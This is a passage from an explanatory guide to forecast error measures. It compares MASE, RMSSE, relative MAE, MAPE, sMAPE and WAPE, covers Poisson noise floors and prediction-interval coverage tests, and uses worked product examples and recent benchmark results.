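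| Product | MASE, Model 1 | MASE, Model 2 | RMSSE, Model 1 | RMSSE, Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.625 | 0.275 | 0.55 | 0.25 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.20 |
| Mean | 0.66 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.66 |

Each product now counts equally. Model 2 is slightly ahead on mean MASE, but Model 1 is ahead on mean RMSSE, because squaring gives more weight to the two weeks when customers wanted 3 and 4 spare parts and Model 2 forecast none. Model 2 had looked twice as good as Model 1 on pooled RMSE.

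### Why a MASE above 1 can still beat the naive forecast

A MASE of 1.2 means the method's errors on the test data were, on average, 20% larger than the naive forecast's errors on the training data. This doesn't show that the method is worse than the naive forecast, as people often assume, because the two sets of errors come from different periods and often from different horizons.

The historical errors are usually for one step ahead, while the forecasts being tested may be for many steps ahead. If a series changes by independent, normally distributed amounts, the naive forecast is the best possible one. Its average error grows with the square root of the horizon, so it is twice as large four periods ahead as one period ahead. Its MASE averaged over horizons of 1 to 12 periods would therefore be about 2.4. Real results show the same effect. *Error measures* cites a tourism forecasting competition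 in which sophisticated methods had a MASE of 1.38 on monthly data, 1.43 on quarterly data and 2.28 on yearly data.

Even at the same horizon, the test period may be harder to forecast than the history. For product C, the naive forecasts for the four test weeks would have been 3, 1, 4 and 0, against actuals of 1, 4, 0 and 3. Their MAE is 3, compared with 2 in the history. Model 2's MAE of 2 is a third lower than the naive forecast's in the same weeks, even though its MASE of 1.00 suggests a tie.

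*Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (Islam and Mohammed, 2026) compares 25 methods on monthly spending by 1,887 customers of a marketplace for technical field service, with errors scaled by those of a seasonal naive forecast. The seasonal naive forecast itself had a mean MASE of 1.235, so a method that scored 1.116 beat it on average, although the paper describes a score below 1 as beating it. *Horizon-resolved Forecastability of Time Series via Auto Mutual Information* (2026) also distinguishes scoring below 1 from beating the seasonal naive forecast, and treats that forecast's own MASE as a comparison of its test errors with its past errors.

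To find out whether a method beat the naive forecast, a forecaster should calculate the relative MAE, which is the method's MAE divided by the naive forecast's MAE on the same periods and horizons. On product C, it is 0.50 for Model 1 and 0.67 for Model 2. Some software labels this ratio MASE, so anyone comparing two reports needs to check which period each denominator comes from.

### The dispute over MASE

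Hyndman and Koehler argue for MASE mainly because it can be used where other measures can't. They compared several measures on three real series: one from a forecasting competition, monthly returns on Walt Disney shares, and sales of a lubricant in large containers. Percentage errors can't be calculated when an actual value is zero. Errors divided by the naive forecast's error can't be calculated when two consecutive values are equal, because the naive error is then zero. Of the measures they compared, only MASE could be used on all three series.

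Because MASE takes its scale from the history, it also works with a single forecast per series, where a relative MAE would divide by a single naive error that could be zero. *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error* (Franses, 2015) adds that MASE fits the standard statistical tests of equal accuracy.

Davydenko and Fildes (2013), in *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, object to how MASE averages across series. They show that it is a weighted arithmetic mean of ratios, each of which is a method's MAE on one series divided by the naive forecast's historical MAE. An arithmetic mean of such ratios favors the forecast in the denominator. Suppose a method's MAE is half the benchmark's on one series and double on another. The ratios are 0.5 and 2, which average 1.25, so the benchmark looks better. If the two swap places, the ratios become 2 and 0.5, the average is still 1.25, and the method looks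 better.

Their second objection is that small denominators produce very large ratios. If a product sold 10 units every week for a year, except for one week in the middle when it sold 11, the naive forecast was wrong by one unit twice in 51 weeks, so the scale is 0.039. If demand then becomes less regular and a method has an MAE of 5 units, its MASE is 127.5. In a range of 100 products where the other 99 have a MASE of 0.8, this one product raises the mean to 2.07.

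### The geometric mean of relative MAEs

Davydenko and Fildes recommend averaging the ratios geometrically, with each series weighted by its number of forecasts. They call the result the average relative MAE, or AvgRelMAE:

AvgRelMAE = exp[(n₁ ln r₁ + n₂ ln r₂ + … + nₘ ln rₘ) / (n₁ + n₂ + … + nₘ)]

Here rᵢ is the method's MAE on series i divided by the benchmark's MAE on the same periods, nᵢ is the number of forecasts for that series, and m is the number of series. With ratios of 0.5 and 2 and equal numbers of forecasts, the logarithms are −0.693 and +0.693, which cancel out, so the result is 1, a tie. If the first series has 12 forecasts and the second has 4, the average logarithm is (12 × −0.693 + 4 × 0.693) / 16 = −0.347, and the result is 0.71. The method's MAE is 29% lower than the benchmark's on average.

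On the three-product dataset, with Model 1 as the benchmark, Model 2's ratios are 0.44, 1 and 1.33, and their geometric mean is 0.84. With Model 2 as the benchmark, the geometric mean is 1.19, which is 1 / 0.84, so the conclusion is the same. The arithmetic mean is 0.92 with Model 1 as the benchmark and 1.34 with Model 2, so depending on the benchmark, Model 2 looks 8% better than Model 1 or Model 1 looks 34% worse than Model 2.

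The geometric mean is also less sensitive to large ratios. For the 100 products in the earlier example, the geometric mean of the MASE values is 0.84 instead of 2.07. For data with extreme series, Davydenko and Fildes recommend leaving out the 5% of series with the highest and the 5% with the lowest weighted logarithms.

GMRAE takes the geometric mean of the ratios of single errors, which favors methods that are usually close but occasionally far off. Averaging the MAEs of whole series is meant to avoid this. In one simulation, two methods had the same error variance and the same RMSE, but one had more very small errors and more very large ones. GMRAE favored that method, with a value of 0.69.

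Very small ratios can distort the geometric mean. If a method is 20% worse than the benchmark on nine products and almost perfect on the tenth, with a ratio of 0.001, the geometric mean is 0.59, which looks like a 41% improvement. A ratio of exactly zero makes the whole average zero. The method also needs several forecasts per series, although Davydenko and Fildes consider the bias from short tests negligible with more than about five.

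Armstrong and Collopy raise a broader objection to relative measures, and it also applies here. Under these measures, cutting an error from 40 units to 20 counts as much as cutting it from 10 to 5, although the first usually saves more money. A geometric mean of ratios also doesn't correspond to any total that a company pays.

Each side is right about a different use of mean MASE. The benchmark's advantage matters when someone uses a mean MASE to judge a method against the naive forecast, which is already unsafe because the two errors come from different periods. It matters less when comparing two other methods, because their MASEs have the same denominators. The difference between their mean MASEs is then the average of their MAE differences, each divided by its product's scale. Small denominators cause problems in both uses, and the geometric mean is clearly safer when they occur.

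Davydenko and Fildes analyzed monthly forecasts for 412 products from a European maker of household and personal care products, whose planners revised the forecasts produced by software. The choice between AvgRelMAE and MASE changed the measured size of the revisions' effect more than its direction. The revisions reduced error by 10% on average as measured by AvgRelMAE, and by about 6% as measured by mean MASE, which fell from 0.96 to 0.90. Both measures showed a large gain for downward revisions. For upward revisions, AvgRelMAE showed a 4% improvement, but MASE was 0.97 before and after, so a company that relied on MASE might have told its planners to stop raising forecasts.

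For a company with many products and at least several forecasts for each, the geometric mean of relative MAEs is the better measure of whether a method generally improves on the current one. MASE is more useful when there is only one forecast per product or when the benchmark has zero error for some products. With either measure, the analyst should also look at the values for individual products, since a few products can determine the average.

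### How recent benchmarks scale and average errors

Most forecasting benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 compare foundation models, which are trained on many series and can forecast new ones without further training. These benchmarks generally measure accuracy with MASE on each dataset, then combine the results across datasets with a geometric mean.

In *fev-bench*, Shchur, Ansari and colleagues (2025) score models on 100 forecasting tasks. They average MASE over all series and forecasts in a task, then divide the result by the seasonal naive forecast's MASE on the same task. They limit each ratio to between 0.01 and 100 and take the geometric mean over the tasks. The skill score is one minus this mean, which gives the average reduction in error compared with the seasonal naive forecast. They also checked that near-zero denominators don't occur in their data, which a company with slow-selling products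 can't assume about its own.

Other benchmarks use nearly the same method. *GIFT-Eval-CTX* (2026) applies it to 78 groups of series, and *t0* (2026) describes it for the 98-task TIME benchmark. *Pythia* (2026) reports results on the MUSE benchmark, which weights 29 groups equally, however many series each contains. *Rethinking Multimodal Time-Series Forecasting Evaluation* (2026) uses the geometric mean because it is more robust to the choice of baseline, and also reports each model's average rank.

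The second division matters because MASE varies widely between datasets. *EIDOS* (2026) lists scores on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark with 97 tasks. On one task the Eidos model has a MASE of 0.757 and a competitor, Chronos-2, has 0.656, which is 13% lower. On another the scores are 4.488 and 4.359, a 3% difference. An arithmetic mean of raw MASE gives more weight to the 3% difference because it is larger in absolute terms (0.129 against 0.101), while a geometric mean of ratios gives more weight to the 13% difference.

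The details of the scaling can change the scores. GIFT-Eval-CTX scales by the one-step naive error when the history is shorter than a full season. Shchur and colleagues warn that an update to a common data-handling library can change the season length that software assigns to a series, and therefore the MASE. Benchmarks also need a rule for missing scores. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (2026) records the MASE as undefined when the scale is zero. When a model crashes on a task, Shchur and colleagues give it the seasonal naive forecast's score.

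In a study of a single company's customers, Islam and Mohammed report both mean MASE and mean RMSSE and treat disagreement between the two as a warning. The neural network DeepAR had the lowest mean RMSSE, 0.806, but the foundation model TimesFM 2.5 had the lowest mean MASE, 0.926. DeepAR's median RMSSE was only 0.523, so a minority of customers with large scaled errors raised its mean considerably.

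Shchur and colleagues report a win rate alongside the skill score. The win rate is the share of comparisons with other models in which a model had the lower error. The two measures can rank models differently. On MASE, FlowState won 70.5% of its comparisons and TabPFN-TS won 63.9%, but TabPFN-TS had the larger average error reduction, 29.8% against 27.8%. A company that has to pick one method for all its products would usually care more about the average reduction, because the win rate doesn't measure the size of an improvement.

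## Using MAPE and other percentage errors

Scaled errors such as MASE put large and small products on a common scale, but few managers know whether a MASE of 0.8 is good news. Nearly everyone understands a forecast that is 10% off. The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) averages errors of that kind. For n forecasts with errors e₁ to eₙ and actuals a₁ to aₙ, the formula is:

MAPE = 100% × (|e₁|/a₁ + |e₂|/a₂ + … + |eₙ|/aₙ) / n

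On product B in the three-product dataset, both models missed by 10, 20, 20 and 10 units against actuals of 100, 80, 120 and 100. The percentage errors are 10%, 25%, 16.7% and 10%, so MAPE is 15.4%. The two 20-unit misses count differently because each is divided by a different actual.

Averaging the percentage errors with their signs gives the mean percentage error, which *Error measures* describes as a relative measure of bias. For product B it is +2.1%, which suggests slight over-forecasting, but the over- and under-forecasts cancel exactly in units, so it is safer to check bias in units.

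### Why businesses use it

Managers can read a percentage without knowing anything about the product. *Application of Facebook's Prophet Algorithm for Successful Sales Forecasting* (2020) describes a forecasting system for retailers and concludes, from contact with clients, that an intuitive relative error was crucial for their acceptance of the system. *Mean Absolute Percentage Error for regression models* (2016) says that relative errors suit finance, where people often measure gains and losses in relative terms, and pricing, where customers sometimes react more to relative changes than absolute ones. Most textbooks also recommended MAPE, according to *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*.

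Gneiting lists the percentage of respondents using each type of error in four surveys of businesses and organizations:

| Survey | Squared error | Absolute error | Absolute percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 | 27% | 19% | 9% |
| 1995 | 10% | 25% | 52% |
| 2006 | 6% | 20% | 45% |
| 2007 | 9% | 36% | 44% |

These figures are rough. Botchkarev (2018), in *Performance Metrics (Error Measures) in Machine Learning Regression, Forecasting and Prognostics*, gives 15% for percentage errors in the 1982 survey. He warns that the surveys differed in their respondents, sample sizes and whether people could choose several metrics, so they show a trend at best. Paul Goodwin points out in *Foresight* that the 2006 survey is based on 86 replies to 480 questionnaires.

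Two later surveys also found that MAPE was widely used. SAS's *More on forecasting benchmarks* (2012) describes one in which 67% of respondents used MAPE or its volume-weighted version. Blue Yonder's *Mean Absolute Percentage Error (MAPE) Has Served Its Duty* cites the other, a 2018 survey of sales and operations planning by the research firm Gartner, in which MAPE was the most popular forecast metric. Blue Yonder, a forecasting software vendor, argues for retiring MAPE.

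Gneiting found that, of 32 papers in the 2008 volume of the International Journal of Forecasting that scored forecasts, 21 used squared errors and 8 used percentage errors. *Operational Research*, a 2023 review of that field, still describes MAPE as very popular in practice and MASE as popular in academia.

### When MAPE is safe

MAPE needs data with a true zero, where zero means none of the thing measured. Sales and working hours have one, but temperature in Celsius doesn't. A forecast of 20°C on a 10°C day is 100% too high, but the same forecast in Fahrenheit, 68°F against 50°F, is only 36% too high. Profit has a true zero, but percentage errors are useless when profit is tiny or negative.

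The actuals should also be well above zero and similar in size. Product A meets these conditions, with sales between 900 and 1,100 a week. Model 1's MAPE for Product A is 6.4%, almost the same as its total error divided by total sales (6.25%). In such cases MAPE is a fair summary and easy to explain.

MAPE can be suitable for actuals that differ greatly in size if the user wants every case to count equally. Blue Yonder's example is forecasting each country's gross domestic product for a policy that should work equally well everywhere. One model might be 3% off for the United States and 200% off for Tuvalu, while another is 4% and 10% off. The first has the smaller total error in dollars because the US economy is about 380,000 times larger, but the second is clearly better for this purpose and has the lower MAPE.

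MAPE weights all cases equally, which is a mistake when large cases matter more. *Loss Functions for Measuring the Accuracy of Nonnegative Cross-Sectional Predictions* (2025) compares MAPE with a loss function that accounts for each area's size, and the two measures rank three scenarios in opposite order. In the baseline, every area has a 2% error. When the error grows in the smallest area and shrinks everywhere else, MAPE rises to 2.5% but the size-aware loss falls from 11.08 to 2.9. When the error instead grows sharply in the largest area while errors generally shrink, MAPE improves slightly to 1.97% but the loss rises to 18.19.

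### How small actuals take over the average

MAPE favors low forecasts because an under-forecast of positive demand can't be more than 100% off, while an over-forecast can be off by any percentage. Patrick Bower, in an opinion piece in Foresight, doubts that forecasters deliberately exploit this asymmetry and argues that other factors influence them far more. Even if he is right, choosing methods by MAPE still favors those that forecast low.

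Small actuals also dominate the average. A one-unit miss in a week with sales of 1 counts as much as a 1,000-unit miss in a week with sales of 1,000. MAPE is undefined when any actual is zero.

Product C had no sales in week 3, so MAPE is undefined for the three-product dataset unless the analyst drops that observation. The table excludes it, leaving 11 forecasts per model.

| Product | MAPE, Model 1 | MAPE, Model 2 | Share of Model 1's total percentage error |
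|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.4% | 2.8% | 9% |
| B | 15.4% | 15.4% | 23% |
| C | 61.1% | 100.0% | 68% |
| All 11 forecasts | 24.6% | 33.9% | 100% |

Product C accounts for 68% of Model 1's total percentage error, although the model missed by only 4 units in those three weeks, out of 314 across all products. Model 1 has the better MAPE because of those few spare parts, even though its error on product A, which makes up most of the sales, is more than twice as large as Model 2's.

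Both problems arose in *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), which compared TimesFM-3, a Google foundation model, with classical methods on eight kinds of simulated series. MAPE couldn't be calculated for any intermittent series because each contained a zero. On another kind of series, MAPE ranked the seasonal naive forecast first, at 2.36%, while MASE ranked AutoARIMA, a standard statistical method, first for all histories of 48 or more observations. The paper attributes the difference to MAPE's asymmetry. Using MAPE can evidently change the ranking of methods even when typical errors are only a few percent.

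### Repairs and how they fail

The most common fix is to drop the periods with zero demand, as the MAPE in the table does. *Mean-Based Error Measures for Intermittent Demand Forecasting* (Prestwich, Rossi and colleagues, 2013) cites a remark that many commercial packages do this automatically. Forecasts for those periods then have no effect on the score. Model 1 forecast 2 spare parts for the week when nobody bought any, and its MAPE would still be 24.6% if it had forecast 1,000.

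Dropping days with zero sales also changes which forecast has the lowest MAPE. Blue Yonder calculates that, for an item with Poisson demand that sells once every 100 days on average, the best daily forecast under this version of MAPE is 1 unit. Its MAPE is 0.25%, because nearly every remaining day had exactly one sale, while the correct average, 0.01, has a MAPE of 99%. A shop that ordered 1 unit a day would stock 100 times what it sells. For an item that sells 10 a day, the best forecast is 9, or 6 if demand is somewhat more variable than Poisson. A shop that orders by these forecasts will therefore overstock the slowest sellers and understock faster ones.

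Prestwich and colleagues tested the same version of MAPE on simulated demand that was zero in 80% of periods and almost always one unit in the rest. It ranked simple exponential smoothing slightly ahead of a variant of Croston's method, which is designed for intermittent demand and smooths order sizes separately from the gaps between orders. But the Croston variant's forecasts were less than half as far from true average demand as those from exponential smoothing. On such data, a constant forecast of one unit would have a MAPE close to 0% while predicting five times the actual volume.

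Another fix is to add a constant to each actual value before dividing. The constant is arbitrary and can change which model scores better. For product C, adding 1 gives a score of 79% for Model 1 and 51% for Model 2, but adding 10 gives 13% and 15%. Kazemzadeh and Naderi recommend reporting which forecasts have an undefined denominator instead of adding a constant without disclosing it.

Dividing by the forecast works when the actual is zero but not when the forecast is zero, so Model 2 gets no score on product C. It also favors high forecasts. Every positive forecast of a zero actual scores exactly 100%, because the error equals the forecast.

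The symmetric MAPE (sMAPE) divides each error by the average of the forecast and the actual. Unlike MAPE, it gives the same score to a forecast of 10 against an actual of 8 as to a forecast of 8 against an actual of 10. But for a given actual, sMAPE penalizes a forecast that is too low more than one that is too high by the same amount. If the actual is 10, a forecast of 9 scores 10.5% and a forecast of 11 scores 9.5%. For the roll of a fair die, the best forecast under sMAPE is 4, slightly above the average of 3.5.

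When the actual is zero, the error equals the forecast and the denominator is half the forecast, so sMAPE is 200% whether the forecast was 1 unit or 1,000. A forecast of zero against any positive actual also scores 200%. If both are zero, the forecast was exactly right but the formula is undefined, so the analyst needs a rule for scoring it.

Dissatisfaction with sMAPE has led to further versions. In a 2025 Foresight special feature on sMAPE, Slawek Smyl proposed a "sparse-proof" version for data with both large values and many zeros. In response, Stephan Kolassa urged forecasters to simulate how any metric behaves in a variety of situations before trusting it.

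Sungil Kim and Heeyoung Kim proposed the arctangent MAPE in 2016 for intermittent demand. It converts each percentage error into an angle, from 0 radians for a perfect forecast to 0.79 for a 100% error and 1.57 for an infinite error, so no single period can dominate the average. However, when the actual is zero, any positive forecast scores 1.57, regardless of its size. The metric also still penalizes over-forecasts more, because they can score up to 1.57 while under-forecasts can't exceed 0.79. Its scores are harder to interpret than percentages.

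The table applies the repairs to product C.

| Repair | Model 1 | Model 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the zero week | 61% | 100% |
| Add 1 to each actual | 79% | 51% |
| Add 10 to each actual | 13% | 15% |
| Divide by the forecast | 75% | Undefined |
| sMAPE | 93% | 200%, or 150% if week 3 counts as a perfect forecast |
| Arctangent MAPE (radians) | 0.79 | 0.79, or 0.59 if week 3 counts as a perfect forecast |

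Whether Model 1 or Model 2 scores better depends on how the analyst handles zeros, and one result depends on how the analyst treats a single week. A percentage error for slow-selling products means little unless the report also explains how it handles zeros.

### WAPE: one percentage for total volume

The weighted absolute percentage error (WAPE) adds up all the absolute errors and divides by total actual volume:

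WAPE = 100% × (|e₁| + |e₂| + … + |eₙ|) / (a₁ + a₂ + … + aₙ)

If all the actuals are positive, WAPE is the same as a MAPE that weights each percentage error by its actual, because the actual in the weight cancels the one in the denominator. Individual actuals of zero cause no trouble, and WAPE is undefined only if total demand is zero. It also keeps MAPE's main advantage of being easy to interpret, since a manager can read it as units of error per 100 units sold.

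| | Share of volume | WAPE, Model 1 | WAPE, Model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 90.7% | 6.25% | 2.75% |
| Product B | 9.1% | 15% | 15% |
| Product C | 0.2% | 75% | 100% |
| Pooled: total error / total volume | 100% | 7.2% | 4.0% |
| Average of the three product WAPEs | | 32.1% | 39.3% |

Pooled WAPE ranks Model 2 first, the reverse of the MAPE ranking, because Model 2 is better on product A, which makes up 91% of the volume. Like pooled RMSE, pooled WAPE does not show that Model 2 fails on the spare part.

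Averaging the three product WAPEs puts Model 1 first again, because each product then counts equally. Kazemzadeh and Naderi point out that the average of series-level WAPEs and the pooled WAPE are different statistics. The average describes a typical product, while the pooled WAPE describes total error relative to total volume. Companies may call either one "our WAPE", so a report has to say which it used.

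Like MAE, WAPE can favor a zero forecast for slow sellers. Companies can also weight percentage errors by cost or margin instead of volume, so, as *Error measures* notes, it is important to agree on one definition within an organization.

### What is a good MAPE?

No single percentage error counts as good for every product, because chance alone causes a larger percentage error when sales are low. Even if the forecaster knows the true average demand, sales still vary around it. If an item's daily demand follows a Poisson distribution with an average of one unit, demand is 0 on 37% of days, 1 on 37%, 2 on 18% and 3 or more on 8%. The best forecast is 1 every day, and its average absolute error is 0.74 units, a WAPE of 74%.

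When average demand is a whole number, the lowest possible WAPE is twice the probability that demand exactly equals that average. For larger averages, this is close to 80% divided by the square root of the average, so it halves when average demand quadruples. The MAPE column below uses Blue Yonder's calculations, which exclude days without sales.

| Average demand per period | Lowest expected WAPE | Lowest expected MAPE, zero days dropped |
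|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74% | 23% |
| 10 | 25% | 29% |
| 100 | 8% | 8% |

The lowest achievable MAPE rises and then falls as sales volume grows, because excluding days with zero sales removes much of the difficulty of forecasting slow sellers. This makes a MAPE target even harder to set than a WAPE target.

A common target of 20% WAPE for all products would therefore be impossible for the item that sells one a day and lenient for the one that sells 100. The person responsible for slow sellers would miss the target every month, however good the forecasts were. The lowest achievable WAPE also depends on the length of the period. For the item that sells one a day, it drops from 74% for daily forecasts to 30% for weekly ones because weekly sales are higher, so a team can improve its score simply by switching to weekly totals.

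Large percentage errors on slow sellers are often just bad luck. In an example from Blue Yonder, a forecast of 1.9 cans of tuna against sales of 1 is 90% off, while a forecast of 91.8 bottles of water against sales of 108 is 15% off. The standard deviation of Poisson demand is the square root of its average. The tuna forecast therefore missed by about 0.7 standard deviations and the water forecast by 1.7, so the water forecast deserves attention first.

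If demand for the three products is also Poisson, and each product's four-week average is its true average, the floors are about 2.5% for product A, 8% for B and 54% for C. Product C has by far the highest WAPE under Model 1, at 75%, but that is only 1.4 times its floor. Product A's WAPE of 6.25% is 2.5 times its floor, so A has proportionally more room for improvement than C.

Comparing MAPE with other companies is even harder. SAS describes a survey with average forecast errors of 39% in consumer goods and 36% in chemicals, but questions whether the respondents all calculated the error the same way. Goodwin discusses a finding that average reported MAPEs rose from about 15% to 24% over two decades. He notes that companies added many products over that period, which may have lowered sales per product and raised MAPE without any change in forecasting skill. *Beyond Forecast Accuracy* (Qu,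 2026) also argues that the same MAPE can mean very different things depending on the industry and type of product.

Kazemzadeh and Naderi decline to set a universal accuracy target. A workable alternative is to set a separate target for each volume range, between the noise floor and the error of a benchmark forecast on the same data. Actual demand is usually more variable than Poisson, so even an excellent forecast's error will often stay above the floor.

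### Rating forecasts against the noise floor

Tichy, Babounikau and colleagues (2022), in *Scaling-aware rating of count forecasts*, grade forecasts against the error that random variation in sales makes unavoidable. To show why this is needed, they constructed artificial forecasts from actual retail sales in the M5 competition, so that the sales at each forecast value followed a Poisson distribution. The forecasts were therefore equally good in every department, but their WAPE was 37% in a food department and 77% in a slower-selling hobbies department, while their MAE was 0.90 units in food and 0.24 in hobbies. A manager using WAPE would try to fix the hobbies forecasts and one using MAE would try to fix the food forecasts, although neither could be improved.

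The rating method has four steps:

1. Group the forecasts into buckets of similar predicted value, such as all forecasts near 10. The authors typically use five buckets for each tenfold increase in volume. Grouping by actual sales would be a mistake, because the bucket with the highest sales would consist largely of days when demand was unexpectedly high, and even a perfect model would appear to under-forecast.
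2. Calculate the metric for each bucket, along with the value that perfect Poisson forecasts would be expected to achieve there.
3. Compare the result with grades from "perfect" to "unacceptable". At a forecast of 10, the variance of actual sales around the forecast would be 10 for a perfect forecast, 18 for an excellent one, 26 for a good one and 136 for an unacceptable one. For other volumes, the allowed variance is μ + f × μ^1.5, where μ is the forecast and f sets the grade. Bias has separate grades.
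4. Convert each bucket's position between the grades to a score from 0% to 100%, then average the scores, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bucket.

The method works with WAPE, but the authors mostly use a related score that evaluates the whole forecast distribution instead of a single number.

On the M5 data, LightGBM, a machine-learning model based on decision trees, was rated 66% ("good"). An average of sales on the same weekday over the last four weeks was rated 57% ("OK"), and a forecast that repeated yesterday's sales was rated 41% ("fair"). LightGBM's forecasts were closer to what was achievable in a household department (rated 76%) than in the food department (65%), even though their WAPE was worse for household (66%) than for food (57%).

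The authors also rated Blue Yonder's next-day forecasts for the British supermarket chain Sainsbury's, covering more than 250 million combinations of product, store and day. WAPE was 37% for fresh food, 58% for groceries stored at room temperature and 75% for non-food products. The ratings were 89%, 80% and 79% respectively, all "excellent". Most of the difference in WAPE came from differences in sales volume.

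The ratings are only as reliable as the Poisson benchmark, which assumes that customers buy one unit each. About one in eight items sold at Sainsbury's was part of a multiple purchase, and the assumption fails completely for products such as bathroom tiles, which customers buy in large batches. Stock-outs cause the opposite problem, because they cut off the highest sales and can make a forecast look better than the supposed optimum. Before rating the Sainsbury's forecasts, the authors removed cases where the model predicted at least 20 sales and none occurred, treating them as stock-outs. This is plausible, but the rule would also exclude any severe over-forecasts.

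The grades are a matter of judgment. The 12 numbers that define them were chosen so that a single forecast for every M5 product would rate as "insufficient" on most metrics, and Blue Yonder uses different values for different industries. The exponent of 1.5 fits both datasets well but has no firm theoretical basis. Buckets with fewer than about 100 forecasts can receive a good or bad grade by chance. Blue Yonder has a commercial interest in the method, since it sells the forecasts that received the best ratings and has filed patent applications related to the paper.

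A company can use the main idea without the grades by grouping forecasts by predicted volume in a spreadsheet and comparing each group's WAPE with its Poisson floor. A group far above its floor is worth investigating, though the cause may be promotions, bulk orders or poor data rather than a weak model. When two models forecast the same products, the floor is the same for both, so comparing their errors directly is usually enough.

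## Checking whether prediction intervals cover what they promise

A 90% prediction interval should contain the actual value nine times in ten. That 90% is the nominal coverage. If k of n intervals contained the actual value, the empirical coverage is k/n.

Suppose Model 1 also issued 80% intervals for the three products. Bold marks the actuals that fell outside.

| Product | Series | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Inside |
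|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Interval | 970–1130 | 970–1130 | 920–1080 | 870–1030 | |
| A | Actual | 1000 | 1100 | **900** | 1000 | 3 of 4 |
| B | Interval | 65–115 | 75–125 | 75–125 | 85–135 | |
| B | Actual | 100 | 80 | 120 | 100 | 4 of 4 |
| C | Interval | 0–3 | 0–3 | 0–3 | 0–3 | |
| C | Actual | 1 | **4** | 0 | 3 | 3 of 4 |

Ten of the 12 actuals fell inside their prediction intervals, so empirical coverage is 83%. This figure includes two actuals for product C that equaled one end of the interval. Counting those two as misses would cut coverage to 67%, so a report on slow sellers should state whether endpoints count as inside.

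Coverage of 83% over 12 forecasts is weak evidence that 80% prediction intervals are accurate. If the outcomes are independent and each interval has exactly an 80% chance of containing its actual, there is about a 98% chance that anywhere from 7 to 12 of the actuals will fall inside their intervals.

### What too much and too little coverage cost

Coverage above the nominal level is also miscalibration. The intervals are wider than that level requires, and a planner who relies on them bears the cost of preparing for too wide a range of outcomes.

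The planner with perishable goods ordered 3,260 units to have an 85% chance of meeting demand in week 53, assuming normally distributed forecast errors with a standard deviation of 489 units. The table shows what happens if the true standard deviation is different.

| True standard deviation | Coverage of the 80% interval | Chance that 3,260 units meet demand | Order needed for an 85% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
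| 350 | 93% | 93% | 3,115 |
| 489 | 80% | 85% | 3,260 |
| 650 | 67% | 78% | 3,426 |

If the intervals are too narrow, the planner runs short in 22% of weeks instead of the intended 15%. If they are too wide, the planner buys about 145 more units than necessary every week, some of which will spoil.

A poor model can make intervals too wide. R-bloggers' *How confident are you?* (2019) gives the example of a model that leaves out seasonality. The seasonal swings end up in the model's errors, which raises the estimated error variance and widens every interval. Such intervals may still contain about the right share of outcomes over a year, with most of the misses in the peak season.

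For slow sellers, some excess coverage is unavoidable because demand comes in whole units. If demand is Poisson with a mean of 0.6 units, an interval containing only zero covers 55% of outcomes and an interval from 0 to 1 covers 88%, so a planner who asks for 80% coverage has to accept 88%.

### Misses above and misses below

About 5% of actuals should normally fall above a 90% interval and about 5% below it. Analysts should count the two groups separately, because an actual above the interval usually means a shortage or overtime, while one below it usually means surplus stock or idle staff.

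The split between misses above and below the interval also helps with diagnosis. Suppose errors are normal and a forecast is too high by half a standard deviation. Its 90% interval will cover about 86% of outcomes, a shortfall that could be mistaken for chance. But 12.6% of actuals will fall below the interval and only 1.6% above it, which points clearly to bias.

A prediction interval can exceed its target coverage and still miss too often on the side that matters. Demand in the hierarchical example is right-skewed, following a gamma distribution with a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.41. A forecaster who assumes normal errors sets the upper end of a 90% interval at 4.33 and the lower end below zero. No actual can fall below the interval, and 7% fall above it, so total coverage is 93%. But a company that stocks up to the top of the interval will run short 7% of the time instead of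 5%. *Error measures* mentions the option of evaluating the two ends separately as quantile forecasts, which is safer for skewed demand.

### How many forecasts a verdict needs

Empirical coverage almost never equals nominal coverage exactly, so the analyst needs to know how large a gap chance could produce. *Error measures* uses Pearson's chi-squared test, which compares the observed numbers of hits and misses with the expected ones. For n intervals with nominal coverage q, of which k contained the actual:

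χ² = (k − qn)² / (qn) + ((n − k) − (1 − q)n)² / ((1 − q)n)

Suppose 90 of 100 actuals fall inside 95% intervals. We would expect 95 hits and 5 misses, so the statistic is 25/95 + 25/5 = 0.26 + 5.00 = 5.26. This exceeds 3.84, the critical value at the usual 5% significance level, so coverage is significantly below 95%. With 91 hits, the statistic would be 3.37 and the shortfall would not be significant. With 100 hits, the statistic would again be 5.26, which is evidence that the intervals are too wide.

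Banks often use a related test, which Paul Kupiec proposed in 1995 for checking risk models. It calculates the probability of the observed hits and misses under the promised miss rate and under the observed miss rate, then doubles the difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities. The critical value is again 3.84. For 10 misses in 100 with a promised rate of 5%, the statistic is 4.13, so this test also rejects the promised rate.

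Prediction intervals may pass a coverage check only because the sample is small. For n independent outcomes, the 95% margin of error around the nominal coverage q is about 1.96 × √(q(1 − q)/n).

| Nominal coverage | Margin with 52 outcomes | With 100 | With 1,000 | Outcomes needed for ±2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | ±10.9 points | ±7.8 | ±2.5 | about 1,540 |
| 90% | ±8.2 points | ±5.9 | ±1.9 | about 860 |
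| 95% | ±5.9 points | ±4.3 | ±1.4 | about 460 |

A year of weekly forecasts for one product is therefore too little data to tell whether a 90% interval covers 90% of outcomes or only 85%. The formula is also rough when the expected number of misses is below about five, as it is for 95% intervals over 52 weeks.

### Misses that come together

These sample sizes assume that each outcome is a fresh piece of evidence, which business forecasts often violate.

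Measured coverage is less precise when forecast horizons overlap. A four-week-ahead forecast made this week and another made next week share three weeks of surprises, so a shock in any of those weeks can push both actuals outside their intervals. *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Delayed Feedback* (El Halabi and Brandt, 2026) cites a recent proof that even the best possible forecasts made h steps ahead have errors that are correlated with the h − 1 errors before them. For a series whose weekly changes are independent and normally distributed, 52 overlapping four-week-ahead forecasts provide about as much information on 90% coverage as 24 independent ones, so the margin of error grows from about 8 percentage points to about 12.

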